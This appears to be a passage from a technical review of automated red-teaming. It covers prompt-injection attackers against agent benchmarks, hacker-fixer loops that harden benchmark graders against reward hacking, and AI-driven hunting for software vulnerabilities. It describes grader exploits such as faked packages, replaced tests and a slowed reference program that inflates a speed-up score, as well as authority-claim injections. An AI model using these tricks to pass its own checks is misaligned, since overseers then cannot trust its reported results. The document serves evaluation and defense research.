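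The restricted attacker thus broke 64% of the scenarios and the general one 40%. Since the scenarios were the same, the restricted attacker broke at least 24% of them that the general one did not.

Restricting an attacker to one technique can help because a search with a fixed budget otherwise has to divide its attempts among several. Suppose a technique works in 1% of attempts on some scenario, and a general attacker uses it in one attempt out of ten. In 150 attempts, the general attacker tries the technique 15 times and has a 14% chance of success with it. An attacker that uses only this technique has a 78% chance. Feedback can make the general attacker use the technique even less, because it tends to return to whatever came closest to working early on. An attacker confined to one technique also has to keep refining it after the first failures, when a general attacker might switch to another.

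The restriction helps only if the technique suits the target, which a tester may not know beforehand. If a tester tries ten restrictions with 150 attempts each and reports the best, a fair comparison would give the general attacker 1,500 attempts. The example is strong evidence that a general attacker does not exhaust a technique in 150 attempts, but weaker evidence that testers should restrict their attackers as a rule.

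### Many techniques or many successes

*AutoPI* tested two strategies for writing injections, using a published list of 34 techniques divided into 132 finer types. In the first, a model wrote an attack of each type for every scenario and then rewrote each failure up to three times. In the second, it started from one attack known to work well and kept rewriting it. Qwen3.6-35B was both the attacker and the target, and each strategy had up to 529 attempts per scenario. The more than 900 scenarios came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks.

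| Strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite one good attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Go through the whole list | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

Both strategies used the same model, so this is a clean test of enforced variety, and neither strategy did better on both measures. With slightly more attempts, the rewriting strategy alone broke 68.2% of the scenarios, and adding those broken by the list-based runs raised the total only to 70.6%. The list-based strategy found many more ways to attack, but mostly in scenarios that the rewriting strategy could already break.

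Whether the list is worth producing depends on what the developer wants. It adds little for a developer who wants to know which scenarios are at risk, but it may help more with repairing the model, since a model that learns to resist one technique can remain open to another. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which developers added attacks built on two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

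A trained attacker called Climbing the Hill provides further evidence that competence matters. It has four billion parameters, far fewer than Qwen3.6-35B, but it was trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. It broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, about as many as the list-based strategy broke in 529 attempts. When its total compute, including training, equaled that strategy's, it had broken 84.1%. General ability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, is therefore a poor guide to attack success once some attackers have had specialized training, a limit that Panfilov and colleagues had anticipated.

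The trained attacker's successes were much alike, though. More than 99% of them included a claim of authority, and together they covered 21 of the 34 techniques. The list-based strategy covered more techniques with fewer successes. In samples of 98 successes each, it covered 22.9 techniques on average, and the trained attacker covered 16.5.

Counting techniques from a list favours a search that works through the same list. To limit this bias, the labelling procedure saw only the text of each attack, not its author or intended technique. A check with embeddings, which doesn't use the list, gave a less clear result. The list-based strategy was the most varied on scenarios that the standard attack could not break, but a third attacker, PIMiner, matched or beat it across the full set of scenarios. Six techniques worked only for the list-based strategy and three worked only for the rival attackers.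 Together, the attackers covered all 34 techniques.

The differences are small on a harder target. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the list-based strategy broke six of 97 scenarios, Climbing the Hill broke five, and the standard attack, unchanged, broke four. *AutoPI* reports a lead of 20% to 50% over its rivals, which amounts to one or two scenarios. On 41 scenarios from the competition that OpenAI also used, the list-based strategy broke 14, fewer than either of two trained rivals. Two of those 14 were scenarios that neither rival had broken, which is small but direct evidence that a less successful search can break scenarios that more successful ones miss.

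### Do weaker models spread their finds more widely?

*ASPIRE* splits one search into an exploring part, which looks for new vulnerabilities, and an exploiting part, which confirms and extends promising ones. Used alone, the exploring part succeeded in 40.0% of tests and found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploiting part succeeded in 45.5% and found 24. Together they succeeded in 52.4% and found 96. The exploiting part could only work on leads from an initial survey of the target, so its low count is partly a result of the design. The combined search can also propose up to 16 tests per round, eight from each part, so some of its lead may come from extra tests.

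The paper also ran the same program with four attacker models, which gives direct evidence on whether weaker attackers find more varied vulnerabilities. It measured how evenly each model's confirmed vulnerabilities were spread over attack methods and over consequences, such as a stolen password or an unauthorized payment. The measure is entropy divided by its maximum, so 1 means a perfectly even spread and 0 means everything falls in one category. AgentDyn, the other benchmark here, has more complex tasks than AgentDojo.

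| Attacker model | Success on AgentDojo | Success on AgentDyn | Spread over methods | Spread over consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52.4% | 37.8% | 0.775 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 24.8% | 0.765 | 0.874 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.9% | 32.1% | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 26.5% | 42.3% | 0.768 | 0.593 |

The models hardly differ in how widely their finds spread over methods, probably because the program itself proposes methods to try, but they differ a great deal in the spread over consequences. In this experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3.7 Flash, concentrated its finds on far fewer consequences, even though the program pushed it to explore. Its success rate on AgentDojo was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Luna's, so a low success rate does not explain the difference.

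Flash-Lite beat the stronger Gemini model on AgentDyn, by 42.3% to 37.8%. But each attacker chose its own tests, so a model could get a high success rate by repeatedly returning to a few easy consequences. The target in all these runs was Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the most successful attacker on AgentDojo was attacking a copy of itself and may have had an advantage. When the target was a DeepSeek model that planned its actions in advance, Flash-Lite again came first on AgentDyn, with 41.3% against 29.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna led on AgentDojo, by 55.4% to 48.1%.

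## Weaker models repairing benchmark graders against stronger ones

A weaker attacker may make up for lower ability with information that a stronger one lacks. Two studies from 2026 tested this on benchmark graders. A weaker model that could read a grader's code looked for exploits and repaired the faults behind them. Stronger models then attacked the repaired grader, in most tests without seeing its code. If this works, developers can use today's models to prepare benchmarks and training tasks for more capable ones.

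### Counting exploitable tasks

Both studies build on *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an audit of terminal tasks, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tests for 1,860 such tasks, drawn from five benchmarks, without doing the tasks. They did not give the models the tests' code. A first round of more than 40,000 trials left 395 candidate tasks. The second round's data contain 6,289 attempts, of which 4,848 passed the tests. A judge model classed 3,632 of the passes as exploits and the rest as honest solutions.

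The models followed the instruction to cheat to very different degrees. Opus 4.6 exploited the grader in 45% of its attempts and solved the task honestly in 42%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited it in 69% and solved the task honestly in 2%. Opus's lower exploit rate therefore does not show that it was worse at finding exploits. Bercovich and colleagues do not report how many tasks only one model could exploit, but their monitoring results suggest that the models' methods may have differed. A monitoring model rated how suspicious each run looked from the agent's actions alone. It rated a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest run 95% of the time when the exploit came from GPT-5.4, and 88% of the time when it came from Gemini.

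Three papers report the same 3,632 exploits but different numbers of exploitable tasks. Bercovich and colleagues counted 331 tasks in April, Zhong, Segal and colleagues counted 323 in June (*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, 2026), and Zeng, Zhong and colleagues counted 409 in October (*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, 2026). Both later totals include 238 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. The increase from 323 to 409 is entirely in the Terminal-Bench family of benchmarks, where the count rose from 85 to 171. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, it rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47.

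None of the papers explains the increase. Some tasks appear in more than one benchmark, but counting those twice in the April data would have added only 17 to the total. All 3,632 exploits belonged to the 331 tasks in the April dataset, so the October count apparently draws on other runs as well. The percentages also differ because the June paper divides by 1,968 tasks, which counts the shared ones twice, and gets 16%, while the October paper divides by 1,860 and gets 22%. Divided by 1,860, the June figure would be 17%.

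Many tasks had several exploits. In one SETA task, the agent must set up a virtual display that supports three resolutions. Agents passed it by faking the software packages, the display process, or the program that reports the resolutions. Blocking one exploit leaves the other two open, so they are three failure classes under a narrow repair test. A broader repair, such as moving the grading to a machine the agent cannot alter, might stop all three.

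### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues automated the repair of graders with a loop that works as follows:

1. An attacker model tries to pass the grader without doing the task. It has up to three tries, and sees summaries of its failed ones.
2. If a try succeeds, a fixer model edits the grader or the task's environment to block the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the program discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.
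4. The attacker starts again on the repaired grader. The loop ends after ten rounds, or sooner if all three tries in a round fail.

The solver is necessary because a grader that rejected everything would stop every attack. The early-stopping rule is fairly lax, since an attacker that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts will fail three times in a row 51% of the time.

In the full version, the attacker can also read the grader's code for the first eight rounds, and the fixers working on different tasks share their repairs through a common pool. Gemini 3 Flash was both attacker and fixer. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in one test, Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the finished graders without seeing their code.

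### What the June loop achieved

KernelBench tasks require fast programs for graphics processors, which are scored by their speed-up over a reference program. The 100 basic tasks share one grader, so Zhong and colleagues tested the repairs on a single task, with 49 blind attacks from each of the stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 0% and Opus 4.7's from 61% to 0%, though no successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. They re-scored the same attacks on each version of the grader instead of collecting new ones. Re-scoring is fair for blind attackers, who see neither the grader nor their scores, but it reveals little about attackers who can learn from feedback.

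The repaired grader at first rejected every honest solution too. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference program that did not use a standard method for loading custom code. The reference program therefore still passed when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. After the fixer saw an honest solution fail, it made one more repair, which raised the pass rate of honest solutions to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus and kept the attack success rate at zero.

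On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks where a model acted as solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%. Its honest pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%, so the repairs blocked some legitimate work, but a much smaller share of honest attempts than of attacks.

Zhong and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of exploits that others had published. The table shows its success rate with and without these descriptions after different versions of the loop. The Terminal-Bench starting rates pool three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

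| Version of the loop | KernelBench, blind | KernelBench, known exploits | Terminal-Bench, blind | Terminal-Bench, known exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76% | 62% | 42.3% | 51.6% |
| Neither addition | 20% | 52% | not reported | not reported |
| Shared repairs only | 0% | 6% | 22.3% | 56.2% |
| Source access only | 0% | 2% | 24.0% | 45.9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 16.9% | 39.5% |

Against blind attacks, sharing repairs through a pool helped about as much as access to the source code. On KernelBench, the pool in effect has up to 100 attackers working on the same grader, so it is a form of repetition. With neither the pool nor the source code, the attacker on the test task gave up after two rounds.

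People devised all eight known exploits on Terminal-Bench, most of which replace programs that the grader relies on. Shared repairs without source access did not reduce their success at all. According to Zhong and colleagues, the blind attackers never tried this kind of attack, so the fixers left it open and added code that such attacks could also exploit. If so, repetition failed here because the blind attackers had almost no chance of finding this kind of attack.

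### An exploit that 49 blind attempts missed

On another KernelBench task, the weaker attackers exploited the way the grader calculates speed-up, which is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. An attacker can raise this score by slowing the reference down instead of speeding up its own program. One such attack earned a reported speed-up of nearly 94,000 times. Source-aware attackers in the loop used this idea successfully twice, while none of 49 blind attempts on the same task did.

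Zhong and colleagues point out that a blind attacker could have thought of this. Their standard instructions to KernelBench attackers state the formula. Reading the code seems to have helped the attacker notice that the reference program could be changed.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of source access. The paper does not report how many attempts the source-aware attackers needed. Earlier repairs may also have closed easier exploits in the graders they attacked, which would have given the attackers more reason to look for an unusual one. And if each blind attempt had a 4% chance of finding the exploit, all 49 attempts would still miss it about 14% of the time.

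### Moving the grader out of reach

Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure in October. Before searching for exploits, their program moves the grader into a fresh copy of the environment and transfers only the files on a list of expected outputs from the agent's workspace. The loop then runs for up to 15 rounds, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the weaker model and source access throughout. The fixer can change the grader and shorten the list. It keeps a repair only if a reviewing model approves it, known honest solutions still pass, and a new honest attempt succeeds.

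The main test used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the starting rates do not describe the benchmark as a whole. Claude Opus 5 made three attempts per task under each condition, and a judge model had to confirm that a passing attack was really an exploit. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Stage | Blind attacks | Source-aware attacks | Honest attempts |
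|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| After separation | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

More than two-thirds of the fall in the success of blind attacks came from separating the grader, before the weaker model had searched for anything. Separation hardly affected source-aware attacks, and nearly all of the improvement against those came from the loop.

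The last ten rounds lowered the success rate of blind attacks by only one percentage point, or about three attempts out of 306. Source-aware attacks still succeeded in most attempts, and their success rate was still falling, so someone who tested only with blind attacks would have wrongly concluded that little was left to repair.

The same pattern is stronger on KernelBench. On 53 of its tasks, the success rate of Opus 5's blind attacks fell from 93.1% to zero, but its source-aware attacks still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts. The 0% in the June study came only from attackers that could not read the grader, so similar faults could have gone undetected there. In one KernelBench task, the October loop stopped after three failed attacks in a row. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the work to a processor that the timer did not measure.

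### Information, repetition and a changing target

Zeng and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the procedure on the 102 tasks. The results are again for attacks by Opus 5:

| Version | Blind attacks | Source-aware attacks | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Loop without source access | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Loop without separation | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
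| One repair, with checks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |

The loop lost most of its benefit when the weaker attacker had no access to the code. Starting from the separated grader, the full loop lowered the stronger attacker's success with source access by 33 points, while the loop without access lowered it by only 5. The loop without access also helped less against blind attacks, so the weaker attacker's access was useful even when the stronger attacker had none.

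Extra rounds did not make up for the missing information. Without source access, Opus 5's blind success was 26.8% after two rounds and 25.8% after 15. But the loop can stop when its attacker fails, and an attacker without source access probably fails sooner. The version without access cost about $56 for the whole set of tasks, compared with $153 for the full version, so part of the difference may come from less searching. A fairer comparison would let the version without access keep attacking until it had spent as much as the full version.

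The single-repair versions test whether it helps to attack a grader that keeps changing. In these versions, the attacker made up to 45 tries per task against the separated grader, and the fixer then repaired up to 15 successful attacks at once. With the same kinds of checks on the repair, source-aware success was 83.3%. It was already down to 76.8% after two rounds of the loop, with at most six tries per task, so the loop's advantage does not come simply from more attacks. Once the fixer blocks the easy exploit, the next attack has to be different, whereas 15 attacks on an unchanged grader may largely repeat each other.

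In one software-repair task, for example, the loop's attackers first replaced the tests, then a tool that compared the answers, and then the fixer's replacement for that tool. The single repair dealt with the tests but left the comparison tool open. Opus 5 later broke that version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none. Yun and colleagues' repairs to the target between rounds worked in the same way. The loop's advantage has other possible explanations besides the changing target. A fixer may do worse when it has to deal with 15 exploits at once, and the full loop cost six times as much as the single repair.

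Neither study compared sampling temperatures or used a more random attacker, so neither tested the effect of randomness. Random variation between attempts must have contributed something, since the attacker had several tries, but the weaker versions of the loop had it too, so it cannot explain why the full version did better.

### Source access as a substitute for ability

The October results also allow a direct comparison between an informed weaker attacker and an uninformed stronger one. Zeng and colleagues tested three attackers on the same 102 tasks:

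| Attacker | Original, blind | Original, source-aware | Repaired, blind | Repaired, source-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 99.3% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 82.4% | 7.8% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 83.3% | 8.2% | 40.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the weakest of the three at solving the tasks honestly and had the lowest success rate in blind attacks on the original graders. But with the source code, it did better than Opus 5 without the code, both before and after the repairs, so seeing the code mattered more than the difference in ability between these two models.

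Ability still matters when every attacker has the source code. On the repaired graders, Opus 5 succeeded 1.5 times as often as Gemini when both had the code. This difference was less visible on the original graders because they were so easy to exploit.

Neither study ran a control with a stronger model as the attacker and fixer inside the loop. They show that a weaker model can find and repair enough faults to make a stronger model's attacks fail more often, but not that it finds any fault the stronger model would miss. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, attack success rose steadily with the attacker's general ability, so a stronger model in the loop might well find more faults per try. It is less clear whether it would find more per dollar, because Luna's loop cost about $1.45 per task and could make many more tries before it cost as much as a frontier model.

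The exploits that remained after 15 rounds are also inconclusive. Opus 5 could still break 72% of the tasks at least once in three source-aware attempts. Some of these successes probably used faults that Luna never found, while others may have used faults that Luna found but could not repair without rejecting honest solutions. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three checks on repairs, source-aware success fell further, to 57.5%, but the honest pass rate dropped from 91.2% to 71.2%.

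### BenchJack's checklist

BenchJack, an auditing system that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, gets its variety from a list of eight classes of flaw that have let agents cheat on benchmarks. Its designers drew up the list by studying past cases, and it includes answers the agent can reach, weak text matching, and a grader that shares its environment with the agent. BenchJack directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, check it for each class, and build a working exploit. Simple programs that scan the code for suspicious patterns supply some of the leads.

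BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The 219 flaws are individual findings. Most affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and some cannot be exploited on their own. The major flaws behind the working exploits came from six of the eight failure classes.

The researchers then had a coding agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack still broke 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and 23% in SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of patching cut the share of tasks it could break to below 10% in four of the better-designed benchmarks, and to zero in two of those. The best predictor of whether patches held was whether the agent could influence the place where the grader's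 evidence was produced. This agrees with the large effect of separation that Zeng and colleagues found.

All of these audits used the coding agent Claude Code, so they do not compare stronger and weaker auditors. A final rate of zero means only that this auditor could find no more.

### Two attackers on the same coding tasks

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) compares two auditing models, Claude Sonnet 4 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, which attacked the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both were given the same instructions, the names of the tests to pass, and the start of the correct fix, which the exploit was not supposed to copy. Rajan counted a task as exploitable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on further inputs. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, so Rajan also gives a stricter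 count of patches that differed from the fix on a case the task described.

| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, one run | 11 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 28, 29 and 28 | 12, 11 and 9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the correct fix, three runs | 14, 18 and 15 | 5, 7 and 3 |

The stronger model exploited far more tasks in every run that used the same prompt. Running it repeatedly also helped, since its three runs together covered 35 tasks. Rajan does not report how many of the 11 tasks that Sonnet 4, the weaker model, exploited were among those 35. The combined total could be anywhere from 35 to 46, so we do not know whether Sonnet 4 added any.

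Information helped here as well. Without the excerpt from the correct fix, Sonnet 5.5 often submitted the correct fix, which accounted for 31% of its passing patches. But Sonnet 4 with the excerpt still did no better than Sonnet 5.5 without it. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks, against an average of about 16 for Sonnet 5.5, but it was run only once, so the difference could be chance. Still, the result shows that extra information does not always outweigh ability, and the kind of information may matter.

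Rajan also attacked newer benchmarks with Sonnet 5.5, once blind and once with the tests visible. SWE-bench Pro V2 had exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks, even though engineers had spent 404 hours repairing or removing faulty tasks before its release. Only three of the 129 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a related set of scientific tasks had an exploit, and each exploit required reading the grader.

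Repairs were harder to confirm than exploits. In an earlier part of the audit, Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to block known exploits, and 62% of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct fix. In a run without a check against the correct fix, a judge model reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but Rajan ran the tests and found that they had repaired only one. A weaker model in a hacker-fixer loop therefore needs checks that run the code, and a low attack rate against fresh attackers is better evidence of a repair than a model's assessment.

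### Wrong answers made without a model

Even a weak searcher, a program that used no language model, found faults in the graders. It took the correct outputs for 40 of the scientific tasks, damaged them in preset ways, and submitted them to the graders. The damage included rescaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows and cutting files short. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table with other essential values missing.

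Sonnet 5.5's one-shot attacks had not exploited any of the five tasks. Rajan had also run a coding agent based on Sonnet 5.5 for up to an hour per task, with instructions to try at least three families of attack. The agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of these five, so a very simple searcher had found faults that a far more capable one missed.

The program had an advantage over the model because it started from the correct answers. It also tested how wrong an answer could be and still pass, whereas a model attacking a grader tries to avoid the work. Some of its finds may be of little use to a cheating agent, which would need a nearly correct answer before it could submit a damaged one. They are still faults in the grader, because an honest agent that made the same mistake would receive full marks.

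The program worked through a fixed list of ways to make an output wrong, so its success did not come mainly from randomness, although some of the changes involved noise or shuffling. It produced 780 damaged outputs for 40 tasks, about 20 per task. A search this small can be run alongside a capable attacker instead of replacing it.

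## Which models find which software vulnerabilities

The audits of benchmark graders rarely listed which tasks each attacker broke, so they could not show how much the attackers' findings overlapped. Researchers can measure overlap better in software security, because they can test several models on the same list of known flaws and check each finding by running the code or asking the program's maintainers.

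### Overlap on 898 known flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It had two hours to develop an attack that ran code without permission and read a secret value. The researchers switched off the standard defences, and a judge model checked that each attack used the flaw provided.

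Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, exploited 157 of the flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 120, GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and the other four models exploited between 4 and 15 each. The successes overlapped as follows (the figures of 10 and 3 come from subtracting the published ones):

| Exploited by | Targets |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview only | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 only | 26 |
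| Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 91 |
| Mythos Preview and a weaker model, but not GPT-5.5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 and a weaker model, but not Mythos Preview | 3 |
| Weaker models only | 4 |

Mythos succeeded on 157 targets. Adding GPT-5.5 raised the total to 186, while adding all five weaker models instead raised it to 164. GPT-5.5 therefore added about four times as many targets (29 against 7) for roughly half the price, at about $35 per task compared with about $66 for the five weaker models together. When both strong models were used, the other five added only four more targets.

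The weaker models might have contributed more if they had refused fewer tasks and stopped early less often. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw could not be exploited. The overlap count also omits attacks that used a different flaw from the one provided. GPT-5.5 read the secret value this way 90 times, Mythos 69 times and the weaker models 47 times in total. Wang and colleagues do not report how much those attacks overlapped.

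### Luck and extra time

Each model had one attempt per task, so two runs of the same model could also look complementary. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of success on each of 200 tasks. On average, each of two runs would solve 140 tasks, of which the other run would solve 98 and miss 42. That looks much like the overlap between Mythos and GPT-5.5.

The kernel results are less likely to be due to luck. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws and Mythos 12, although Mythos led 145 to 98 on the other targets. GPT-5.5 therefore exploited at least ten kernel flaws that Mythos did not, which suggests that the two models have partly different strengths.

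Wang and colleagues also gave Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus levelled off at about 15 successes within the first half hour. Mythos was still exploiting new targets well after two hours and had not clearly levelled off by the end. These longer runs raised the number of targets exploited by at least one model from 190 to 239. Opus could have supplied at most about 15 of the extra 49, so most came from giving Mythos more time and perhaps a second attempt. The experiment does not show what Opus would have gained from many fresh attempts, which can succeed where a longer attempt stays stuck.

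Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the benchmark developers' estimate that 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited under these conditions. At 65%, that would be 584 flaws, of which all the runs together exploited 239, or 41%.

### The dispute over Mythos's showcase bugs

ExploitGym gave the models the location of each flaw. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased flaws that the model had found itself, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and a subtler 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

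*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search. The model first ranked each project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then searched different files, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, and ran the program to test suspected bugs. Another copy checked the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced the showcased flaw along with several dozen other findings. Anthropic thus combined a strong model with a deliberate spread across files and many repeated runs.

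Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that sells AI security scanning, replied that far cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight cheap models, most of them with downloadable weights, the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw and some context about its input. All eight detected the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. On the OpenBSD flaw, one model worked out the whole problem, a second worked out part of it, and the rest missed essential steps. Qwen3 32B judged the FreeBSD flaw correctly but called the OpenBSD code robust.

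Fort argued that "a thousand adequate detectives" covering a whole codebase would find more bugs than one brilliant detective who has to choose where to look. The experiment did not test this, because the models did no searching. Fort acknowledged that they received the relevant function directly, often with hints, and that a real search starts from a whole codebase.

A reader raised a second objection after giving one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function and finding that it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and 12 of the 18 runs raised a false alarm. Three models flagged both the original and the repaired version every time. Their success on the original function therefore isn't evidence that they can recognize the flaw, since a program that always printed "vulnerable" would have scored the same. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right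 about both versions in every run.

### Whole files instead of single functions

Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, ran a less guided test. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight tries per file. The table shows how many tries named the right function at all, and how many named it as the main finding:

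| Model | OpenBSD, named at all | OpenBSD, main finding | FreeBSD, named at all | FreeBSD, main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No try gave a fully correct account of either flaw. But Opus and Qwen had opposite strengths, and the gaps of 0 against 8 and 7 against 1 are too large to be luck. Because Semgrep repeated each test, this is better evidence that models complement each other than ExploitGym's single attempts, although it covers only two flaws. Qwen, which was not one of the three models Semgrep classed as frontier, pointed to a function that Opus missed every time. In seven of the eight tries, though, someone using Qwen would have had to look past its main finding to see that function.

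The models did much better when given only the relevant function. Opus and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight tries, which is close to Fort's result. Semgrep's summary that none of the models found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints" depends on a strict standard for what counts as a full explanation. Semgrep did not test Mythos, so it is unknown how Mythos would have done with the same prompt and eight tries.

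### Scanning a whole kernel with a cheap model

AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, came closer to testing the thousand-detectives idea. Fort built a simple scanner that examines every file separately. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews its findings over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the code. Fort ran the scanner with GPT-5.4-nano on the FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files. The scan took ten hours, and all of the project's experiments together cost less than $100.

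Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. Fort used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same subsystem as Mythos's showcase flaw. The security team began investigating another, a memory error that had apparently been there for 26 years.

The scanner's results also partly address the objection about isolated code. Given the whole 1,653-line file with the showcased FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4-nano found the flaw in two of three runs and GPT-OSS-120B in all three. Neither reported it in the repaired version. These results look better than Semgrep's because the scanner had several stages and prompts tuned to this type of flaw. Fort's tests did not include the harder OpenBSD flaw, and the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had already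 found. Some of those were not found by any model.

When Fort gave the larger GPT-5.4 the same file, it found the 26-year-old error in all three runs, compared with two of three for the nano model, so this is not a case of a weak model finding something that a strong one could not. The nano model's advantage was that it was cheap enough for Fort to run on every file.

### Successive scans of curl

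*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how Mythos scanned curl, a widely used program for transferring data, in May. The scan listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's maintainers, who decide which reports describe vulnerabilities, accepted only one, of low severity. Earlier AI tools had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities, but Stenberg notes that they came first and had easier bugs to find.

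Other searchers then found more vulnerabilities in curl. AISLE says that curl's next release fixed 18, and that AISLE had found six of them, researchers using Anthropic's models one, and researchers using OpenAI's models one. In August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's security scanner could find anything further. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE then submitted 29 findings, and that the maintainers accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

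Mythos's empty list was weak evidence of what a different searcher could find, as was the zero estimate for the strong searcher in the worked example of the coverage formula. But these results do not show that weaker models beat stronger ones, because AISLE's commercial system is more elaborate than its cheap scanner, and Fort does not say which models the system used on curl or how much the search cost.

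Official credits are also a poor measure of overlap. AISLE reports that it and Anthropic each received credit for three security advisories in one FreeBSD release cycle, and that Anthropic did not find or report AISLE's three. But the first person to report a flaw normally gets the credit, and the maintainers then fix it, so two searchers with identical abilities could end up with entirely separate lists of credits.

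### The cost of false alarms

A scan that costs little to run can still take people a lot of time to check. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who sells a course on this kind of work, reran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. clearbluejar read all 30 findings that the Gemma model's run had marked as valid. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw.

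Both models seemed to have missed the known flaw on the first run. In repeats of the failed step, Gemma caught it all 17 times, and the other model kept it in 11 of 14 reviews. Repetition fixed the misses with little extra work, but it would not reduce false alarms alone, and each new run can add some.

An extra stage made the same model check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, which cut the 30 findings to five. In a separate test, this check kept the known flaw all five times, but clearbluejar does not say whether it kept the one real defect among the 30.

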